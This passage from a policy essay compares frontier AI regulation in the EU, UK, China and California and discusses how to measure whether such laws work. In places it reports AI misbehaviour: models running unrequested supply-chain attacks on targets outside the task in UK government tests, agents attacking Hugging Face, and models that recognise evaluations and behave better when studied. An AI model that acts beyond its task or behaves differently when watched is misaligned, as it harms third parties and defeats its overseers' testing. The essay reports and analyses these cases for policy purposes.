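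The AI Act requires every EU country to set up or join an AI sandbox. A company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance on the law during the work. It can halt the tests if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. A company that follows the plan in good faith doesn't face fines from the authority for breaches of the act, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. At the end it receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance. The report becomes public only if both sides agree, but authorities must publish annual accounts of what they have learned.

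These mainly test AI systems, because the rules stay the same while the products change. Supervisors may still discover that a rule is unclear or pointless and report this. The AI Growth Lab, a UK proposal from October 2025, would come closer to testing a rule, since ministers could temporarily relax particular regulations for participating companies and observe the results.

Sandboxes suit narrow products better than frontier models. A hospital can try a diagnostic tool on 200 patients and switch it off, so the worst outcome would be limited, though possibly tragic for some of them. A frontier model can show dangerous abilities while its developer is still testing it, as the July incidents did, so limiting the number of customers does not limit the harm. A sandbox for such a model would have to restrict what the model can reach, which the test environments that failed in July were supposed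 to do.

The Commission must check every year whether to change the EU AI Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and it must evaluate the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It can also update the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law, so the threshold can follow the technology fairly closely. But a fundamental flaw in the act could last for years unless legislators intervene, as they did in 2026.

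### The United Kingdom's testing without a law

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to find the right legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a bill by the start of December 2026. Existing regulators apply existing laws on matters such as privacy and financial services. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the result "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating it.

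The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a government body that employs scientists to test frontier models. Developers give it access to their models before release under voluntary agreements. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* that its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year. AISI publishes many of its findings but has no power over the companies it studies.

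This access has produced evidence that the public would otherwise not have. In September AISI described tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, with OpenAI's protections against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) that nobody had asked for, against targets outside the task. An earlier OpenAI model did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI has also published findings on Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, under the heading "unsanctioned agent behaviour". Simulations with the safeguards off let any government compare two models under the same conditions, though they don't show how often customers would see such behaviour.

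In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) access to new models turned out to depend on the US government. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, a British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

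The US administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

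Members of Parliament want legal powers instead. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British approach. These include the lack of any right to test a model, any duty to report incidents and any power to stop a release, as well as weak protection against "irreversible release", mainly the publication of weights that nobody can recall. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a regulator separate from AISI. That regulator could pause dangerous training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

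Keeping the tester separate from the regulator may help engineers speak more freely, because the scientists they talk to can't fine their employer. But a British statute would also have limits, since the committee itself points out that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer might then skip the British market, or the US government might object again.

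The UK government has so far committed to less than the committee asked for. In October it promised to consider how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and energy. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) left the details for later. According to Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a technology policy research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers.

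On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted an international agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI away from bad actors. He will seek it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the principles but pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published the next day, announced a cabinet committee on AI and further work on the cyber bill but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

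Britain's approach guards against writing the wrong rule too early. It places little burden on developers, and if the government later legislates, it will know more about the models than most governments do. The danger is that AISI finds a serious problem, the developer disagrees, and nobody in Britain has the authority to delay the release.

### China's approval before launch

China regulates AI services through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, created a filing system for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching such a service, a company must submit a description of the algorithm and its uses, along with a self-assessment. The CAC then issues a filing number and publishes a short entry.

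The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, added a security assessment for services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. For example, a company in Hangzhou that has trained its own language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It submits an application form, a report on its own security assessment, its terms of service, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

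The company does the first round of testing itself or hires someone to do it. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the method in a 2024 technical document, which became the model for a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The company must also have at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The provincial office then tries the chatbot itself and passes the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision.

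If the CAC approves the service, it assigns a number and adds the service to a public list. Chinese officials call this "filing", but it works much like a licence because the company can't lawfully open the service to the public without it. A company that only builds an app on another company's approved model goes through a simpler registration with the local office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had counted 302 approved services and 105 registered apps.

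The limit on refusals is sensible because a chatbot that refused everything would pass a test that counted only bad answers. Few safety rules elsewhere set numerical limits on both bad answers and refusals. But the 31 risks are mostly about content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination, infringement of copyright or privacy, and inaccurate answers in fields like medicine. None of them is about whether a model could break into computers, escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Chinese standards officials discuss such dangers in their AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

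The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a far more capable model and use it internally without an assessment under these rules. It is also unclear whether publishing a model's weights for download counts as offering a service. This matters outside China because Chinese developers publish more and more of their models this way.

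China's rules on services that imitate human personality and emotional contact, such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user talked about suicide, and a guardian's consent before a child used a service for emotional companionship. These harms are common enough to count, and a regulator can change the two-hour reminder if it doesn't work. In this way the rules are more like teenage driving laws than rules on catastrophic risk.

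The Chinese approach guards against an uncontrolled chatbot spreading content that the government considers dangerous. Its main gap for frontier AI is that a model could pass every test and still have abilities that nobody looked for. Outsiders can read the rules, the testing standard and the lists of approved services, but not the self-assessments or the officials' test results. As a result, nobody abroad can tell how many applicants fail or whether the approved chatbots keep performing as they did in the tests.

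### Local pilots before national rules in China

China has also long tried policies in a few places before adopting them nationally, which officials call moving "from point to surface". The central government approves or tolerates a trial in a city or province, local officials report on it, and Beijing may then extend the version it prefers to more places and eventually write it into national rules. The best-known example is Shenzhen, which became a special economic zone in 1980 and tried market policies that later spread across the country. Unlike an American state, a Chinese city experiments with the central government's permission, and Beijing can end the trial or order other places to copy it. This solves the problem of states ignoring each other's results, but it depends on honest reports from officials who want to please their superiors. Economists have also found that pilots often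 take place in unusually favourable locations.

Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed regulations on the AI industry in 2022. Shenzhen's regulation lets companies test low-risk AI products that meet international standards, even if no Chinese standard exists yet. A separate Shenzhen regulation that year allowed driverless cars on approved roads and set out who is liable after an accident. A city can monitor the products in these trials and withdraw them if necessary.

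China did not try out its generative AI rules locally before adopting them nationwide. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and seven national agencies issued the Interim Measures that July. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer could do with text collected from the internet. The final version required them only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The drafters made this change because companies and scholars objected to the original rule, before any service had operated under it.

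## What can be measured with few developers, few jurisdictions and no disasters

In a comparison like the one between Florida, which had a teenage driving law, and Alabama, which did not, researchers attribute any improvement in Florida beyond Alabama's to the law. They assume that the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. This method needs a group that the law does not reach, reasonably stable conditions and an outcome that happens often. None of these is currently available for frontier AI laws.

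Developers sell the same models everywhere, so a law that makes a company more careful in California also benefits Texans, and a comparison of the two states would show no difference even if the law worked well. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by comparing firms just above a legal threshold with firms just below it. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 begin at $500 million in annual revenue, but only twelve companies worldwide had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, and too few of them are near that threshold to compare.

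CSIS found that the state bills that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. Those twelve companies published their frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024 and before SB 53 took effect. A law that mostly requires what companies already do will have a small effect that is hard to detect.

Meanwhile, the models keep changing. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes how, in the year after SB 53 passed, AI advanced strikingly in mathematics and coding, and risks that had been hypothetical became documented. A rise in incidents after a law takes effect may therefore be due to more capable models, and a fall may be due to better safeguards that companies would have used without the law.

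### The statistics of an event that has not happened

The largest obstacle is that the catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent have not happened. Suppose five developers have each run frontier models for three years without one. If every developer has the same yearly probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the years are independent, the chance of no catastrophes in those 15 developer-years is (1 − *p*)^15. This equals 5% when *p* is about 18%, so 18% is the upper 95% confidence bound on each developer's yearly risk. If the risk were 5% a year, there would be no catastrophes 46% of the time.

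To show that a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1% a year, researchers would need about 300 developer-years without one, because at a 1% risk the chance of seeing none in that time is about 5%. Five developers would take 60 years to accumulate that many. Even 1% is not especially safe, because if each of five developers ran that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 40%.

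Comparing two rules takes much longer. Suppose the yearly risk is 2% under a weak rule and 1% under a strict one, so the strict rule halves the danger. Researchers normally want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual formula for comparing two proportions then gives the developer-years needed under each rule:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

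The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference the study is meant to detect. If the twelve companies with safety frameworks were split evenly between the two rules, the study would last nearly 400 years and involve about 70 catastrophes, roughly 46 under the weak rule and 23 under the strict one.

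Even these figures are optimistic. They depend on the risk staying constant, but each new generation of models may change it. They also depend on companies failing independently, but companies use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. So if a country with a strict law and a country with no law both go five years without a catastrophe, we learn almost nothing about which chose better.

Researchers therefore have to use proxies, things they can count that should rise or fall with the risk. A proxy can mislead if it has little to do with the risk, or if companies can improve the number without becoming safer. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, long enough to see how some of the proxies perform.

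### What companies promise

The easiest proxy to check is whether a developer has published a safety framework, but this is a weak indicator of risk because the framework can be vague, so its quality is more informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning.

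These scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they could serve as a baseline if somebody repeats the exercise. They measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what the companies do, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could raise its score by improving its document without changing its practices, and a careful company with a short document would score badly.

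Companies also change their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified the changes. Companies had published accounts for eight of the revisions, and those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. The accounts mentioned some of these changes only in general terms and left out 30% altogether.

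Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had described one danger threshold as AI substantially speeding up AI research, "e.g. 2x". A later version dropped the number, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

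SB 53 doesn't seem to have made the accounts more complete so far. They failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law caused the increase. But SB 53 requires a company only to justify a revised framework, which it can do in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change, and a marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. The exact percentages are uncertain because Zhu did much of the coding with language models and nobody checked it independently.

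Readers can compare two versions themselves, as Zhu did, if both are available. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosted them. Readers can still see the company's list of changes, but they can't check it against the withdrawn versions.

### Whether companies keep their promises

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Once a model reached a high level of cybersecurity risk, the framework called for special safeguards against it acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group argued that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said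 it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model, according to Fortune (2026).

It is hard to say who was right, partly because OpenAI wrote the rule and then interpreted it while applying it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Such promises are hard to break, so compliance rates could be highest among the companies that promised least. A legislature that looked only at compliance would then reward vague promises.

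### Incident reports

Incident reports should track risk more closely than frameworks do, because they describe what models have done. Under SB 53, developers send confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. The legislature and governor will see them, perhaps without details that companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The state has not yet published an official count for the first year, and its first summary is due in 2027.

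The clearest evidence comes from the attack that agents running on OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face in July. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an SB 53 report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

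In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain how such a serious event could fall outside the law. Nobody was injured, so only the law's clause on models that deceive their developer could have applied. Often a developer can't know whether an incident meets that clause until it has investigated. They argue that the law should not require developers to have this information before they report, because incident reports are supposed to produce it. Incident counts in New York and Illinois will have the same gap because those states use the same definition.

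The gap may be large. California's Attorney General has described the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). It isn't clear whether any of the others met SB 53's threshold. If none did, OpenAI's official total would include none of them.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. A company that watches its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the more careful company may look more dangerous, and the simplest way for a company to lower its count is to monitor less. The summaries of internal risks that large developers send the state have a similar weakness, because they cover only "any assessment" that the company makes, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. Arnold and Llerena warn that when no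 minimum standard applies to such assessments, a company has a reason to make fewer or weaker ones.

After the July attack, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If every company had to monitor to the same standard, their incident counts would be easier to compare. The state would also have to publish more detail, because its anonymised summary would not distinguish ten incidents at one company from one at each of ten companies.

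### Audits, tests and whistleblowers

Auditors can see records that the public can't, so audit findings could be one of the better proxies. These laws haven't produced any yet, because the first mandatory audits, in Illinois, start in 2028. The closest equivalent is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July attack, for which OpenAI let the two research organisations into the company. OpenAI limited them to a period of 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. A company that can set the scope of an audit can keep its worst failures out of the findings without hiding any document the auditor asks for. Zhu points out that an auditor who checks only against the current framework will also accept every unannounced weakening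 of it as the standard.

Developers also publish safety test results, which are useful for comparing models but have become harder to trust. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts contributed to, warns that testing before release is becoming more difficult because models increasingly recognise when they are being studied, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its scores will make it look safer than it is, even if the company tried to be honest.

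Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has left out of its documents. But SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters had hoped because late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law also exempts employees' reports from public records requests, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The number of reports would be a weak measure anyway. A year with few reports could mean that companies are well run, that employees are afraid, or that the people who know about a problem have no protection. A company could also lower the number by restricting sensitive information to a few senior staff. A single detailed disclosure might still teach legislators a great deal.

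### Enforcement and cost

Enforcement depends on what prosecutors find out, so a year without cases can mean that companies behaved well or that prosecutors lacked information. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, which are much older and broader grounds than SB 53. No company seems to have been fined under SB 53 itself.

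OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has tested the allegations. Bonta wrote in the complaint that the full extent of the violations was unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wrote that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state's chief lawyer still could not get basic facts about dangerous incidents when a transparency law had been in force for almost a year. The lawsuit may produce more of these facts, since courts can order companies to hand over internal records.

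Compliance costs and delays don't show whether a law reduces risk, but a legislature needs to know them to decide whether the law is worth keeping. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report what compliance costs, and there seem to be no public estimates from its first year. Companies could easily exaggerate, for example by counting safety work they would have done anyway or by blaming the law for a release that was late for other reasons. Investment figures are also weak evidence of the law's economic effect. The Los Angeles Times cited an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, which suggests that the law isn't driving investors away. But half the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, in a boom that would probably have happened without SB 53.

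### The evidence dilemma

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the problem facing legislators as an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, but if they wait for good evidence, society may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Opponents of state AI laws can point to the first risk, and supporters to the second.

Legislators can write a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. It recommends policies that generate evidence, such as systems for reporting harmful events, and lists whistleblower protection and outside evaluation as ways to increase transparency. It also argues that legislators should not wait for observed harm, and that simulations,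 adversarial testing and the history of other industries count as evidence too. Including such evidence gives researchers more to analyze than catastrophes alone, which are too rare for useful statistics.

SB 53 follows this approach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California's experience can give the federal government real-world evidence for its own policy. Singer and a co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also worked on the 2025 report that shaped the law, so they are not neutral. They still recommend stronger evaluation and ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

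The reply seems right in principle, because a disclosure rule is easy to repeal and can inform a stricter one. But it depends on the law producing evidence that people would not otherwise have, and SB 53's first year is disappointing in that respect. Most of what the public learned about the July attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary account and researchers whom OpenAI chose to admit. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of events such as stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They would also let agencies demand details and share them with officials who can act. This would produce more evidence without giving a state the power to stop a release. But it would not help if the first serious event were an irreversible failure, because the report would arrive after the harm.

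### How China chose its pilot sites

Better data would not help much if a trial took place somewhere unrepresentative, and governments often choose such places. The best evidence comes from China's local pilots. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang used government documents to identify more than 600 policy trials that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. In more than 80% of them, the places that hosted the trial were more economically developed than the national average.

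Wang and Yang traced much of this pattern to differences in officials' incentives across levels of government. They also found that local politicians put extra resources into making trials succeed, which the country could not repeat when the policy became national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results, so a policy could look better in its trial than it proved elsewhere.

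California's results could mislead for similar reasons, although nobody chose it as a test site in this way. SB 53's heavier duties apply to some of the world's richest AI developers, which have large legal departments and mostly had safety frameworks already. They also have a reason to behave well while Congress is deciding whether to replace state laws. Even if SB 53 works for them, it may fail with a new company that has a powerful model and little revenue, or in a state whose agencies have less expertise. Results from the European Union's Code of Practice could also mislead, because companies choose whether to sign it.

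When a government reports that its AI rules are working, it helps to know which companies it regulated, what those companies would have done without the rules, and who counted the failures. California's first incident report, due in 2027, will be an early example. If it lists few incidents, the main reason may be that SB 53's definition of an incident excluded events like the July attack, so a low count alone would not be a good reason for legislators elsewhere to copy the law.

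## Whether AI laws spread by learning or by copying

By July 2026, before California's first incident report, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that use SB 53's thresholds and its definition of an incident. A month earlier, the policy blueprint in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had called on Congress to base a national law on the three states' legislation. Political scientists call the spread of a law from one jurisdiction to another policy diffusion. The laboratory argument depends on legislators adopting a law because it has worked somewhere else, but laws also spread for other reasons.

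### Four reasons to adopt another state's law

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes four ways that policies spread. According to *Transnational diffusion*, scholars who study how policies spread between countries use much the same list.

| Route | Why legislators act | What an observer should see |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The law seems to have worked elsewhere | Successful laws spread more than failures, and only once results exist |
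| Imitation | They want to resemble a jurisdiction they admire | Smaller places quickly follow larger ones, whatever the results |
| Competition | They fear losing business to rivals, or gain by matching them | Adoption depends on what nearby rivals have done |
| Pressure | A more powerful government rewards or punishes them | Adoption follows grants, threats or a binding higher law |

In Shipan and Volden's example, a child who keeps away from a hot burner after seeing somebody touch it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because his older brother did is imitating. It is harder to tell which of these legislators are doing. If a large city bans smoking in restaurants and a smaller neighbour follows, the smaller city's council may have studied the results, copied a city it looks up to, or stopped worrying that diners would go to the larger city instead. Researchers therefore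 have to look for cases where the four routes by which laws spread would lead to different outcomes.

### What researchers found about other laws

The best evidence of learning from results comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, which helps states insure children from poor families. Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) studies the changes that states made to the program between 1998 and 2001. Earlier researchers had usually followed each state, year by year, until it adopted a policy, but Volden followed pairs of states. This lets a researcher test whether Ohio moved towards Indiana's policy and whether that policy was doing well at the time. Gilardi and Füglister's *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (2008) is a practical guide to the method.

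Volden found that states were more likely to follow states with successful policies than states with failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that lowered costs and for changes made by legislatures rather than agencies. States also tended to follow others with similar politics, populations and budgets. Conditions for learning were unusually good because many states ran versions of the same programme at once, and officials could count the insured children and measure the cost.

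Smoking bans spread by several routes at once. Shipan and Volden followed the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco. As a sign of learning, they used the share of the state's population living in other cities that already had the law. When that share was ten percentage points higher, a city's odds of passing the law in a given year were 49% higher.

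Shipan and Volden measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city had acted, as San Francisco might for Oakland. Cities whose larger neighbour had acted were three times as likely to follow. Much of this effect turned out to be learning, though, and the increase in the odds shrank to a little under 60% once the analysis allowed for all four routes at once. Imitation also faded quickly. Its effect fell by almost half when they looked at what other cities had done two years earlier, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

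Competition discouraged some cities from acting. A city with three neighbours of its own size that lacked the law had 14% lower odds of passing it than a city with no near neighbours, presumably because smokers could easily eat elsewhere. State intervention mostly made local action less likely. A city's odds of passing a smoking law fell by 26% if the state passed its own and by 94% if the state restricted cities' power to legislate.

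Shipan and Volden had no record of how well each city's law had worked, so they measured the opportunity to learn instead. They defend this on the grounds that other researchers had shown that smoking laws work and that cities rarely repealed them. They accept that it is harder to tell what anyone is learning where evidence of success is limited. Such evidence is limited for frontier AI laws, so counting the states with a law like SB 53 would reveal little about whether SB 53 works.

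Party politics has since become a much stronger influence. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, collected 602 state laws adopted between the 1950s and 2020. They estimated how a state's odds of passing a law it didn't yet have depended on whether similar states had passed it. They measured similarity by distance, population and economy, presidential voting, and which party controls the state government.

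Until the 1990s, distance was the best predictor of whether a law would spread from one state to another, and party control was an unreliable one. By the 2010s, party control had become the strongest predictor for states where one party held the governorship and both legislative houses. Such a state's odds of adopting a law were about 90% higher if other states under the same party had adopted it far more often than chance would explain, and about 50% higher if nearby states had. Allowing for similarity in voters' opinions hardly changed the effect of party control, so the parties themselves seem to be driving much of the pattern.

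For example, when US states could choose to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, the federal government at first paid the whole cost for newly eligible people and later paid 90%. States that voted Republican mostly held back, even though a larger share of their people would have benefited. In the 1960s, how a state voted had not predicted how soon it joined Medicaid.

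DellaVigna and Kim warn that most of their findings do not establish causes. For a smaller group of laws, they used other economists' estimates to separate effective laws from ineffective ones, and found that party politics had become more important to the spread of both. *Who Are Your Neighbors?* (2021) differs slightly. It finds that the influence of neighbouring states declined while that of ideological similarity stayed fairly stable, which also means that politics became more important relative to distance.

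DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of an imaginary law that California passes in 2000. The law moves mainly through the West under the patterns of the 1990s, but under those of the 2010s it reaches the Northeast, Oregon and Washington, while Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. Frontier AI laws have so far passed in California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats control the whole state government, and Utah's bill died. Three laws are too few to test a statistical model, and the Utah bill had a Republican sponsor. Still, the map looks more like the spread of a party's policy than like neighbours learning from one another.

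### What legislators could have known, and when

Checking whether a law spread by learning or by copying can start with timing, which needs no statistics. Shipan and Volden write that policymakers "cannot learn about policies that have not yet been tried".

In December 2025, Governor Hochul negotiated the changes that brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. SB 53 did not take effect until the following month, so New York could not have been learning from its results.

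CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on a less controversial version, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. This looks like imitation, although New York is not a small jurisdiction copying a larger one, and companies had their own reasons to want one standard. Federal pressure may also have made a modest law look safer. In the month Governor Hochul signed New York's bill, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones.

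Competition for business probably mattered less to the spread of AI laws than to the spread of smoking bans. Diners can go to a restaurant in the next town, but a developer that moves to Texas must still obey New York's law if it sells in New York. A state therefore gains little by being more lenient, and both the state and the companies gain something when its rules match those elsewhere.

Illinois had a better chance to learn. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 six months after SB 53 took effect, although OpenAI was already citing the bill as a model on 2 June. By then legislators could read the frameworks that companies had published and follow the dispute over whether OpenAI had broken its own framework. They could not see California's incident reports, and nobody had yet audited a developer under a state law. So legislators could have learned from SB 53's first months that outsiders struggle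 to check a company's promises, but not whether mandatory audits solve that problem.

The idea of audits also predated SB 53, and Illinois legislators kept an audit provision that legislators in California and New York had dropped.

New York and Illinois could observe that a governor who had vetoed one frontier AI bill was willing to sign another. Legislators do learn from this kind of political success. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) distinguishes it from policy success, and lawmakers may copy either. A legislator who wants to pass a bill has good reason to start from a text that a governor has already signed, but the signature shows only that the text was politically acceptable.

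Independent verification organisations, the private bodies that California authorised in September 2026 to assess AI systems, are spreading in a similar way. According to CSIS, Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted the model as of June, and a Republican and a Democrat in Congress put it in a draft federal bill that month. At least two states seem to have acted before California, although Senator McNerney's office called California's framework the first of its kind in the nation. None of these states can have had much experience with the model to offer the others.

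Shared wording can also show how laws spread, but DellaVigna and Kim did not have the text of the laws they studied, so they could not tell how much of the spread came through lobbyists, party rules or groups such as ALEC that supply "copy-and-paste" bills. Even with the text, shared wording would not prove that legislators copied without learning, since they may borrow a clause because it worked. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying, because legislators would not borrow it for that reason. SB 53 does not require a developer to report stolen model weights until somebody is hurt, and the laws in New York and Illinois have the same gap. New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois added audits, so neither state copied blindly. But legislators in both states adopted the definition that creates the gap before anyone had seen which incidents it would cover.

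### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California learned something between its two bills, but legislators had only arguments to work with, because the first bill, SB 1047, was vetoed and never tried. Governor Newsom's main public objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give people a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

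SB 53 was already before the legislature when Bommasani and colleagues published their report for Newsom in June 2025. The final bill has the transparency duties and whistleblower protections they favoured. They also favoured outside evaluation, which legislators added as a requirement in July and removed before the final vote.

A provision that addressed Newsom's own objection was also dropped from SB 53. An earlier draft required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those trailing the leading companies, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Legislators could then have extended the law to them. CSIS thinks this could have eased Newsom's concern. The law he signed still covers only the developers of the largest models.

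The expert report seems to have influenced what legislators considered, and negotiation decided how much of it they enacted. Arguments, like laws, can spread between states. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how people describe smoking restrictions, found that some of the descriptions used in a state depended on how common the restrictions were among the states it tends to follow. "Transparency" may have spread in this way, as a description of frontier AI law that most people involved could accept.

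Jurisdictions can reasonably learn from arguments about a rule, and before anyone has tried the rule, arguments are all they have to learn from. But nobody finds out whether an argument was right until somebody acts on it.

### Which provisions survived

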